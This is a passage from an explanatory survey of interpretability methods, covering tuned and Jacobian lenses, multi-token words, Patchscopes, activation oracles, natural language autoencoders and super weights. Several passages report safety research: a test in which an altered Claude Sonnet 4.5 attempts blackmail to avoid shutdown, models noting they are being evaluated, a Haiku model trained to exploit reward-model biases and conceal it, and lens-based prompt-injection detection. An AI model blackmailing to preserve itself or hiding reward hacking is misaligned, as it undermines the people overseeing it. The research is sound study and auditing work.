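Each layer has its own matrix M and vector b, and training adjusts them to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of P(v) × ln(P(v)/Q(v)) over all tokens v, where P is the model's probability and Q is the lens's. It is zero when the two predictions are identical. If the model gives "mat" 88% and "sofa" 12% while the lens gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.33. The target is the model's own prediction, so nobody has to label any data.

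The matrices are large, however. For Llama 3.1 8B, each lens has 4,096² + 4,096 = 16.8 million numbers in M and b together. A full set for Llama 3.1 405B, with six lenses per layer to cover the attention and MLP blocks too, would have over 200 billion numbers.

Pettyjohn and colleagues made the lens smaller by writing M as the identity matrix plus the product of two matrices, one with 64 columns and the other with 64 rows. A lens for Llama-3.1-8B then has 528,384 numbers, about 3% as many as a full-sized one. On GPT-2 Small, the smaller and full-sized lenses gave the same top token 88.8% of the time at the last layer, but only 56.7% at the first.

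Comparing two predictions over the whole vocabulary also takes a lot of memory. Pettyjohn and colleagues calculate the KL terms exactly for the most likely tokens and estimate the rest from a random sample, which cut peak memory on GPT-2 Small from 16.3 to 8.2 GB. With the narrow matrices, they could train the 482 lenses for LLaMA-3.3-70B. On Llama 3.1 405B they ran only eight training steps, using 96 GPUs, which shows that training is possible at that size but didn't produce finished lenses.

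Trained lenses can be better than the logit lens at detecting prompt injections. Pettyjohn and colleagues gave a detector the 70B model's layer-by-layer predictions on clean prompts, then had it score clean and attacked prompts by how unusual they were. On one set of science questions, a randomly chosen attacked prompt scored higher than a clean one 80% of the time with the trained lenses and 68% with the logit lens.

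The tuned lens can also miss intermediate steps, because a lens trained to predict the final answer tends to give that answer at every layer. In one test on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model had to think of Mars to arrive at the answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network, and "Mars" never ranked first. In roughly the first third of the layers, the matrix M had barely changed from the identity, so almost all the improvement over the logit lens came from b, which is the same for every input.

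### The Jacobian lens

That test is from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 paper in which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-lens also corrects for differences between layers, but its matrix comes from measuring how changes to a hidden state affect the output.

Suppose we slightly increase one coordinate of the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t. The remaining layers process the altered vector, and the final hidden states at position t and all later positions change a little. The Jacobian is the matrix of these sensitivities: its entry in row i and column j is the change in final coordinate i per unit of change in coordinate j. The J-lens uses an average,

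J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onward, and 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text. The readout is

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

Including later positions lets a word score highly if the model may use it several tokens from now. Averaging over unrelated prompts keeps the effects that a direction usually has and cancels those that depend on a particular text.

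A backward pass computes the sensitivities by going through the network from output to input. The calculation takes one pass per coordinate for each prompt, so a model with 4,096 coordinates needs about 4.1 million passes for 1,000 prompts, although a program can process many together. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough to beat the other two lenses. Once the matrices exist, each readout takes only one more matrix multiplication than the logit lens.

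### Two lenses on the same vector

Suppose a model's hidden state has two coordinates at each position, and its vocabulary is "the", "legs" and "spider", with unembedding vectors (1, 0), (0.5, 0.6) and (0, 1). An observer copies the hidden state (3, 1) from a middle layer.

To get the J-lens, we average the Jacobians measured on two prompts. On the first prompt, increasing the first coordinate by 0.01 increases both final coordinates by 0.01. On the second, the same change increases the second final coordinate by 0.01 but decreases the first by 0.01. On both prompts, increasing the second coordinate by 0.01 increases only the first final coordinate, also by 0.01. The Jacobian therefore has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0) on the first prompt, and rows (−1, 1) and (1, 0) on the second. In their average, which has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), the first coordinate's opposite effects on the first final coordinate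 cancel out.

Multiplying the hidden state by this average gives (1, 3). The scores, leaving out the rescaling, are:

| Token | Logit lens, from (3, 1) | J-lens, from (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 3 | 1 |
| "legs" | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| "spider" | 1 | 3 |

The logit lens ranks "the" first and "spider" last, and the J-lens reverses the order. In this model, the later layers turn the first coordinate into the second, and the logit lens does not account for this change.

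We can also multiply the unembedding by J first, which gives each token a J-lens vector in the middle layer. The token's score is the dot product of that vector with the hidden state. For "spider", the J-lens vector is (1, 0), although the unembedding vector is (0, 1).

### Readouts from Claude

Gurnee and colleagues mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they give a layer's position as a percentage of the network's depth.

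In one example, the model was asked to "Count to five and introspect deeply," and it counted to five. In the middle layers, the top J-lens tokens included "thoughts" and "AI", which relate to the instruction to introspect, and "halfway" and "done", which relate to its progress in counting. Neither "halfway" nor "done" appears in the prompt or the output. In the last few layers, the readout switched to the next token of the count.

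In another test, the model copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2 without writing it down. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the readout changed from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then, at later layers, to "seven". In the larger Claude Opus 4.5, given the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the top token was 21 about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

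A reader who already knows the answer can easily find a fitting word in a list of tokens. For a stricter comparison, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts for which they knew the intermediate word in advance, and chose one position in each prompt to look for it. The word never appeared in the prompt and was never the predicted next token. The J-lens recovered more of these words than the other lenses in every set. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions and larger for tasks such as rhyming and correcting typos. The tuned lens recovered the fewest words.

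The order is different for predicting the model's next token, where the tuned lens does best and the J-lens worst. A lens that predicts the output well may therefore be a poor choice for finding the steps that lead to it.

### Swapping one word for another

The readout "spider" could still be a by-product of a calculation elsewhere. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues replaced one word with another inside the hidden states and let the model continue.

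To swap two words, the method first finds the combination of their J-lens vectors closest to the hidden state, which gives an amount for each word. It then exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. In the toy example, the vectors for "spider" and "the" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the state (3, 1) contains an amount of 3 for "spider" and 1 for "the", and the swap produces (1, 3).

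On the question about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" at every position changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. In a rhyming couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night," the readout at the start of the second line included "fight", and the line ended in "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it.

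Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 two-step questions like this one, with a randomly chosen replacement from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The vector for "ant" might contain a little of the answer "6", in which case the swap would change the output without the model working anything out from "ant". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swaps of the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses that word before it has the answer.

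They also found the intermediate word's direction without the J-lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that imply the same word and subtracting the average over all words. They split each direction into a part made of at most 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer in 61% of 90 trials, although that part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when they also held the word's J-lens amounts at their original values. The remainder apparently worked mainly by causing later layers to write the new word in a form that the J-lens covers.

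Swaps are much less reliable when the same swap has to work for many questions. Replacing "France" with "China", for example, should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. Most failures involved words that were only weakly present in the readout before the swap, especially number words.

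A word can also appear in the readout without being needed for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and the J-lens showed the language's name whatever the task was. After they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

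### Removing the strongest words

Gurnee and colleagues also removed words without replacing them. At each position, over a range of layers, they took the ten highest-scoring J-lens vectors and removed the hidden state's component along each. They kept any token among the ten most likely outputs, because removing those would have blocked the answer itself.

With the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a text is positive or negative, and find answers in a passage hardly changed. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an unaltered Haiku 4.5. Its performance on math problems fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps replaced some of the words it would otherwise have had to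 hold internally.

A more targeted removal changed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in a safety test. The model acts as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. The J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the vectors for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. In most of the altered runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so its suspicion of being tested only partly explained its good behaviour.

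### Words the lens misses

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether the average Jacobian is too inaccurate across so many layers. After about 92% of the depth, the readout is mainly the next token. Between these depths, some lists of top tokens still make no sense to a human reader.

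The lens has one vector per vocabulary token, so "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) is one attempt to go beyond single tokens. The readout also doesn't show how its words are related. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a model counting a spider's legs or one reading about eight spiders.

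The J-lens leaves out most of what a hidden state contains. There are more J-lens vectors than coordinates, so a combination of enough of them could produce any hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time, with positive weights, and call the set of vectors that can be built this way the J-space. In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors fitted a typical hidden state better than random vectors would. Together they explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random vectors explained. Much of the rest of the hidden state concerns grammar and bookkeeping, such as the length of the current line.

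Twenty-five vectors may represent fewer than 25 ideas, since several of the words may describe the same thing, as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. An experiment with lists supports this. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had read so far were among the top 25 tokens in at least one middle layer, and only one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared among the top 25 tokens in at least one middle layer within the first few items, including animals it hadn't read yet. The J-lens was evidently showing the category through its members, so a reader can't assume that the model has seen, or is about to say, every word in a readout.

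Other researchers have criticized the averaging itself. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) argues mathematically that it favours tokens the model will produce soon, and that unimportant positions add noise. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* similarly notes that the Jacobians at some positions point to tokens that the hidden state doesn't stand for. Gurnee and colleagues tried leaving out some kinds of position, such as the first few in each prompt, and saw no meaningful improvement, though another way of choosing positions could still help.

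### Tests on open models

Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude because it is a closed model, but Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced free code and an online demonstration for open models. In the commentary that Anthropic commissioned, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model. On the Gemma prompt about the animal that spins webs, *J-Space* used the J-lens and found "spiders" at layer 21 and as the top token in layers 22 to 24. The logit lens had shown "spider" only after layer 26.

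*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes a larger test on 19 open models with 410 million to 14 billion weights. The researchers added one word's J-lens vector to the hidden states about halfway through the network and checked whether that word became the most likely of 1,500 candidates. In 18 of the models, this worked for 92–100% of the 300 words tested. In Qwen3-8B, it worked for 52% at that depth but 98.7% further up the network. The vectors therefore affect the output as expected in many kinds of model, although this test doesn't show that the models use them for reasoning.

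*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compares the J-lens with the logit lens as tools for editing, using a chat version of Gemma-3-4B. Its software displays the hidden states as a grid of tokens and layers, and a user can decode or change any state and rerun the layers above it.

The first experiment added a word's vector to the last token's hidden state to try to force a particular answer. The word's unembedding vector, which the logit lens uses, worked for at least 90% of items from layer 6, 7 or 8 onward, depending on the task. The J-lens vector worked only from layers 22 to 30. At layer 8, the two vectors for the same word were almost perpendicular.

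This seems to conflict with the result on 19 models, but that result came from changing all positions from 16 onward, not only the last. A J-lens vector partly represents a word's effect on later tokens. No later tokens exist yet at the last position, so much of that effect is lost.

Zahedi and colleagues then tried to change what the model was reasoning about by replacing "France" with "Japan" in the hidden state of the token "France". They checked whether the model answered "Tokyo". At the J-lens's best layer, the country swaps succeeded in 73% of cases with J-lens vectors and in 2% with unembedding vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the logit lens as largely useless for interventions. This matches the country swaps but not the first experiment, where the unembedding vectors worked much better.

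For antonyms and translations, neither kind of swap succeeded more than 7% of the time. Copying the whole hidden state from a prompt with the other word worked in 80–88% of cases, so the necessary information was there. Zahedi and colleagues think the averaging caused these failures. A country's name has much the same meaning everywhere, but "flat" has 24 senses in the dictionary they used, and an average over many texts blurs them. Consistent with this, words with more senses tended to rank lower in the J-lens readout at their own position.

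### Readable in two places, used in one

*MicroLens* reports its clearest result for questions such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In a typical question about a US city, the state was among the J-lens's top five tokens at the city's position from layer 7, but among the logit lens's top five only from layer 22. Layer 7 is about a fifth of the way through Gemma's 34 layers, so the finding that the first third of Sonnet 4.5 is unreadable does not hold for all models.

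Replacing "Texas" with "California" at the position of "Dallas" changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The same kind of swap worked in 92% of 40 US pairs at layer 21, and in 98% of pairs with cities in other countries. Zahedi and colleagues made these edits strong, adding four times as much of the new word as they removed of the old one. The results show that the model can use the inserted word to produce the capital, but they may exaggerate how much it normally relies on such words.

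"Texas" is also readable at the last position of the prompt, from about layer 23, but swapping it there produced the new capital in at most 8% of US pairs. For the Dallas question, the model answered "California" instead of the state's capital. A display of decoded words would show "Texas" at both positions, but not that editing it changes the reasoning at only one of them.

Replacing the whole hidden state at "Dallas" with one from a question about Oakland changed the answer up to layer 24, but not from layer 25 on. Replacing the hidden state at the last position changed the answer only from layer 25 on. An edit to a readable word can therefore fail because its information has already moved to later positions.

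Pettyjohn and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they used their trained lenses to look for toxic words in an 8-billion-weight Llama model. The outputs of the MLP blocks showed the weakest signs of toxicity, but editing them reduced it the most. Across the six kinds of location they tested, edits tended to be less effective where the signs were stronger. Six is too few to establish a general pattern, but the result is a reason not to choose where to intervene from a readout alone.

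Zahedi and colleagues also asked whether a model has its answer before it writes its reasoning. They told Gemma to think step by step on 400 questions and kept the 258 that it answered correctly. For each one, they checked whether the answer was a lens's top token at any layer and any position before the first word of the reasoning. Because attention is causal, these hidden states contain nothing from the reasoning. As a control, they ran the same check for a plausible wrong answer.

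| Type of question | Answer found with logit lens | Answer found with J-lens | Wrong answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Two facts | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Several steps in a row | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Putting objects in order | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

For most questions about a single fact, the answer was already readable before the model wrote out its reasoning. For the ordering puzzles, the right answer was no easier to find beforehand than a wrong one, and the model seems to have solved them while writing. Zahedi and colleagues made no edits in this experiment, so they can't say whether the early answers determined the final ones or whether the model worked out the answers again in the written steps.

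## Words of several tokens and descriptions in sentences

A language model can receive the word "patrolling" as two tokens, "pat" and "rolling", neither of which relates to guarding a place. The lenses in the previous section score single vocabulary tokens, so they have no entry for such a word. If the model treats "patrolling" as a unit, it has to combine the pieces as it runs.

### Token erasure

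In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this process in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They trained linear probes, which multiply a hidden state by a matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. Separate probes predict the token at the hidden state's own position, the next token, and the tokens one, two and three places earlier. Each layer has its own set of probes, trained on 428,000 tokens of varied text.

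At most positions, the probes' accuracy in identifying the current and earlier tokens fell gradually from layer to layer. At the last token of a name or multi-token word, it dropped sharply in the early layers. In "Star Wars", for example, the probes soon can't identify either "Star" or "Wars" from the hidden state at "Wars". The effect appeared in 5,063 factual prompts and at the ends of 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia, but it was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of names. Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure and think it happens because the model replaces the individual tokens with a representation of the whole word or name.

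Late layers must still contain some information about the tokens, because SIPIT can identify the tokens from those layers too. The probes' failure shows only that a single matrix can no longer recover them.

Feucht and colleagues used the effect to list the units that a model seems to work with, which they call its implicit vocabulary. For a sequence of n tokens, they calculate

score = (drop for the last token itself + drops for tokens inside the sequence − drops for tokens outside it) / (1 + 2n).

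A drop is the amount by which the probability a probe assigns to the correct token falls from layer 1 to layer 9. Each position has two drops, one for the previous token and one for the token before that.

Suppose "patrolling" in "the guard was patrolling" is split into "pat" and "rolling", and the probabilities of both tokens drop by 0.7 at the position of "rolling". The score subtracts three drops for tokens outside the word: "was" and "guard" at the position of "pat", and "was" at the position of "rolling". If each of these is 0.1, the score is (0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3) / 5 = 0.22. The subtraction lowers the score of a sequence that is only part of a longer unit.

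A program scores every sequence in a document and keeps the highest-scoring ones that don't overlap. It found 1,808 recurring sequences for Llama-2-7B in 500 Wikipedia articles. Some were words or names, such as "North Dakota", "Mediterranean" and "intermittently", and others were fragments, such as "enn State" and "Eurocop". Only 44.9% were multi-token words or names, and the list contained less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles.

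For Llama-3-8B, only 5% of 892 sequences were multi-token words or names. The model's token vocabulary is four times larger, and its list has more phrases, such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income". These phrases may be real units for the model or mistakes of the method, and nobody has a correct list to check them against.

### The inner lexicon

Later in 2024, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, in *From Tokens to Words*, tried to recover a whole word from the hidden state at its last token. They first checked whether Llama-2-7B represents real words differently from nonsense words made by shuffling tokens. A simple classifier compared each hidden state with the four most similar ones whose labels were known. It was right 89% of the time at layer 13, but only 61% when it used the hidden state at the second-to-last token, so the difference mostly appears once the word is complete.

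They also split ordinary single-token words, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the hidden state at the last piece with the model's input embeddings. At layer 15, the closest embedding was that of the original word in more than 80% of cases. When typos caused the split, the figure was about 40%.

Real multi-token words have no embedding to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" and replaced X with the hidden state of the word's last token. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's hidden state produced the word. Kaplan and colleagues suggest these words may be missing from the model's inner lexicon, but the prompt may also have failed to elicit them.

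They concluded that the model retrieves whole words from its MLP blocks, partly because for 85% of words an MLP update pointed to the word before the hidden state did. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, dispute this. They too split single-token words, and found that whether the model recognizes a word can depend on where it is split. After "ad" and "vanced", Llama-2-7B predicts words like "technology", as it does after the intact "advanced". After "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

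To find where the model combines the tokens of a split word, Busigin and Pinter copied activations from runs on successful splits into runs on failed ones. "Poor", split into "po" and "or", works well, but "error", split into "err" and "or", does not. For pairs like this, which share the last token, copying one attention output in the model's second layer moved the failed run 53% of the way toward the other word. For pairs that share the first token, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output had almost no effect, but copying the MLP output of the same layer moved the failed run 53% of the way. Attention therefore brings in information about the first token, and the MLP combines it with the last.

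When Busigin and Pinter increased the strength of that MLP output from zero to normal, the similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They argue that looking up a stored word would have produced a sudden jump. They found the same two stages in twelve models, but they could test only words that also exist as a single token, because other words, such as "patrolling", have no intact version to compare with.

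*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* describes a lens-like method for longer expressions. The method uses the source text and a first token to propose candidate phrases, derives a direction for each phrase from its wording alone, and compares that direction with the hidden state. It can find only phrases that are among the candidates.

### Patchscopes

The "repeat this word" prompt is an example of a Patchscope, a technique that inserts a hidden state into another prompt and lets a model continue. Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, demonstrate it with "Diana, Princess of Wales". They copied the hidden state at "Wales" from each layer of a 40-layer model, then gave the model a list of names with short descriptions, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", that ended with the placeholder "x". They replaced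 the first-layer state at "x" with the copied state, and the model described whoever it represented.

For names in general, the descriptions usually became accurate within the first 20 layers. The placeholder "x" should come late in the prompt, because if the copied state is inserted at a later layer, the tokens after "x" have already used information from the original placeholder.

Researchers can also use a Patchscope to extract a particular fact from a hidden state. If they insert the hidden state for "Spain" in place of x in a prompt about the largest city in x, the model should output "Madrid". Hussein and colleagues compared such prompts with probes trained to predict the same facts. In early layers, the Patchscopes did better on seven of eight tasks, but in some later layers the probes did better on four. The scoring was generous, because they counted an answer as correct if it appeared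 among the first 20 outputs for any layer where they inserted the state.

When the model answers "Madrid", the copied vector may have contained only "Spain". The model could have added the city from its own weights, as it would for the written word "Spain". A linear probe doesn't store geographical facts, so part of the Patchscopes' advantage over the probe may come from the model that reads the vector.

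### Training a model to answer questions about activations

An ordinary model is not trained to read vectors from its own middle layers. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains a model to answer questions about such vectors. The training examples come from artificial conversations in which the assistant has an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The model receives vectors from the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and the instruction provides the correct answer.

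In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended this training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts to the LatentQA conversations, along with a task in which the describing model predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the copied activations. The resulting model, which they call an activation oracle, is a copy of the model under study with a small set of additional trained weights. Training one for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on one H100.

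The prompt contains a question mark as a placeholder for each copied vector. After the second layer, the software changes the placeholder's hidden state h to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖,

where v is the copied vector and ‖ ‖ stands for a vector's length. For example, if h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the new state is (3, 9). The formula gives every copied vector the same length as the state it joins, so vectors from different layers need no separate adjustment.

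*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) finds problems with the LatentQA conversations and the token prediction task. It proposes better conversations, activations from several layers, and a stronger injection.

### Answers that don't come from the vector

A describing model can answer correctly without learning anything about the other model's processing. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on several common tests, a model that saw only the original text did at least as well as the methods that read activations. A describing model could also work out the text from the activations and answer from that.

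The paper proposes a control for this. One model turns the activations back into text, and another, with no training on activations, answers the question from that text. If the two together do as well as the describing model, the describing model's answers may contain nothing that wasn't in the prompt.

In a stricter test, researchers train a model on an invented fact, give it a prompt that doesn't mention the fact, and ask the describing model about the resulting activations. In one such test, PersonaQA, the facts concern fictional people. The model might learn that Maria Silva's favourite food is pizza and then receive only "My name is Maria Silva". According to Karvonen and colleagues, LatentQA models did only slightly better than chance on the original version, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

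Karvonen and colleagues built their own version and added tests with models that conceal information. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each produced hints about a secret word without stating it, as in the game Taboo. The oracles had been trained only on the unmodified models, so the planted facts were not in the oracles' weights.

| Test | Correct answers from the oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
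| Secret word in Taboo | 21% | 4% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| Secret instruction, encoded in the prompt | 59% | 52% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| PersonaQA, open models | about 14% | about 5% for an untrained copy |

The Taboo and PersonaQA results are evidence that the oracles can get information from the activations that isn't in the prompt. The result with the encoded instruction is weaker evidence, because the instruction was in the prompt in another form.

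The oracles were still wrong in most cases on both tests. They often guessed because they had not been trained to express uncertainty. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, having the model continue a sentence like "The secret is..." worked better than the oracle. The low PersonaQA score may be partly due to the models under study, which answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but scored close to chance on yes-or-no versions.

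The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic in which simple rewording changed the scores of the team's own oracles by up to 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

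### Turning a description back into a vector

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), the main subject of that paper, needs neither questions nor known answers. It consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden state in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor produces an approximation of the hidden state from the description alone. The closer the approximation is to the original, the higher the description's score.

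Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean hidden state).

Suppose there are only two hidden states, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each is at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor produces (0.96, 0.28) for the first and (0.28, 0.96) for the second, the squared error is 0.08 for both, and the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84. A reconstructor that always produced the mean would get 0.

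The verbalizer writes nonsense without preparation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read text excerpts and list what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor on these summaries gave a fraction of 0.3–0.4. They then gave the verbalizer higher rewards for descriptions that led to better reconstructions, and continued to train the reconstructor. This raised the fraction to 0.6–0.8.

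A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because the two parts could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points, and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so they don't depend much on the exact wording.

However, these changes would not reveal a consistent mistake. Suppose the verbalizer described every text about spiders as being about ants, and the reconstructor learned to turn "ants" into the vector for spiders. The reconstructor would then recover the vector perfectly from the false description, even after it was translated into French.

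Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method. His paper, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the descriptions were specific enough to pick the right hidden state out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But linear probes were better at classifying the same hidden states. Chalnev took the 95.7% mainly as a sign that the method's two parts worked together, not that the descriptions were good.

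The descriptions contain some false statements. For example, Anthropic's verbalizer incorrectly described a text about Korean history as mentioning a particular historical source. Statements about the general theme were true more often than statements giving names or quotations, and statements repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true statement usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether any single statement was true. Further training didn't make false statements noticeably less common.

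*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides some evidence that the descriptions do more than repeat the prompt. On tasks such as identifying the native language of people who wrote essays in English, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read descriptions of four to eight hidden states than when it read the text itself. This was true for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. However, the verbalizer is also a trained copy of Qwen3-8B, so it may have worked out some of the answers itself.

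### Changing the vector or the description

Another check is to change a hidden state in a known way and see whether its description changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.6. Descriptions of its hidden states sometimes mentioned that it was being tested even when its written answers didn't. The researchers subtracted the model's activations on an ordinary prompt from its activations on a prompt that said it was being tested. The result is a steering vector, also called a control vector, which researchers add to hidden states to change a model's behavior in a chosen way.

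Adding this vector made mentions of testing more common in the descriptions on all six evaluations the researchers tried, and subtracting it made them less common. The descriptions therefore respond to the hidden states, but the frequency of such mentions doesn't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. In one evaluation, the written answers showed more suspicion than the descriptions did, apparently because the researchers had decoded only 50 tokens from each long answer.

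The researchers also ran the test in the other direction, by editing a description. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", turned the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and added the difference to the hidden state. The edit worked as intended about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

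The added vector might have just made the word "mouse" more likely, so another experiment avoided naming the answer. Opus 4.6 had instructions that rewarded even numbers, and when a user asked for an odd number, it almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions increased odd answers more than a random vector did. But the behaviour itself was fragile and did not reappear when the researchers used Anthropic's public interface.

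Both experiments mainly test the reconstructor. A vector that points from "rabbit" to "mouse" might change the rhyme even if the original hidden state contained no plan to use "rabbit".

### A planted objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted secret. The model had learned about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training had taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide this.

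The NLA's descriptions sometimes mentioned the Oxford study, even for general prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?" Automated auditors using the NLA could find the cause of the model's behaviour without access to its training data. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, did not reliably help them do this.

This result is harder to interpret than the one for activation oracles, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model. Its weights already contained the invented study, so its descriptions could have included the study without getting it from the hidden state. However, NLAs for a later layer started from the same weights, and their descriptions named individual biases rather than the idea of reward-model bias, which suggests that the hidden state did matter.

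A cleaner test would use a verbalizer that had never learned about the study. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA trained on an original model reconstructs activations from lightly fine-tuned versions almost as well as it reconstructs the original's. Such an NLA could describe the altered model's hidden states without having the planted facts in its own weights.

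## What a single stored number means

Lenses and describing models work on whole vectors, not single numbers. Researchers can say quite precisely what a few weights do by themselves. Most other numbers have no individual meaning, because a model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts.

### One weight out of 7 billion

Llama-7B, a model that Meta released in 2023, stops producing sensible text if someone sets a single one of its weights to zero. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, describe this weight and similar ones in other models, which they call super weights. (The group that built DMI-Lib is a different one, although both first authors are called Yu.)

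In Hugging Face's version of the model, the super weight is `layers[2].mlp.down_proj.weight[3968, 7003]`. Layer numbering starts at 0, so `layers[2]` is the third layer. The matrix `down_proj` is the last step of the MLP block and turns the block's expanded vector of 11,008 numbers back into 4,096 numbers for the residual stream. The super weight is in row 3968 and column 7003, so it sets how much number 7003 of the expanded vector adds to coordinate 3968 of the residual stream.

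The table shows what happened when Yu and colleagues set weights to zero. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

| Version of Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
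| Without the 7,000 other largest weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |

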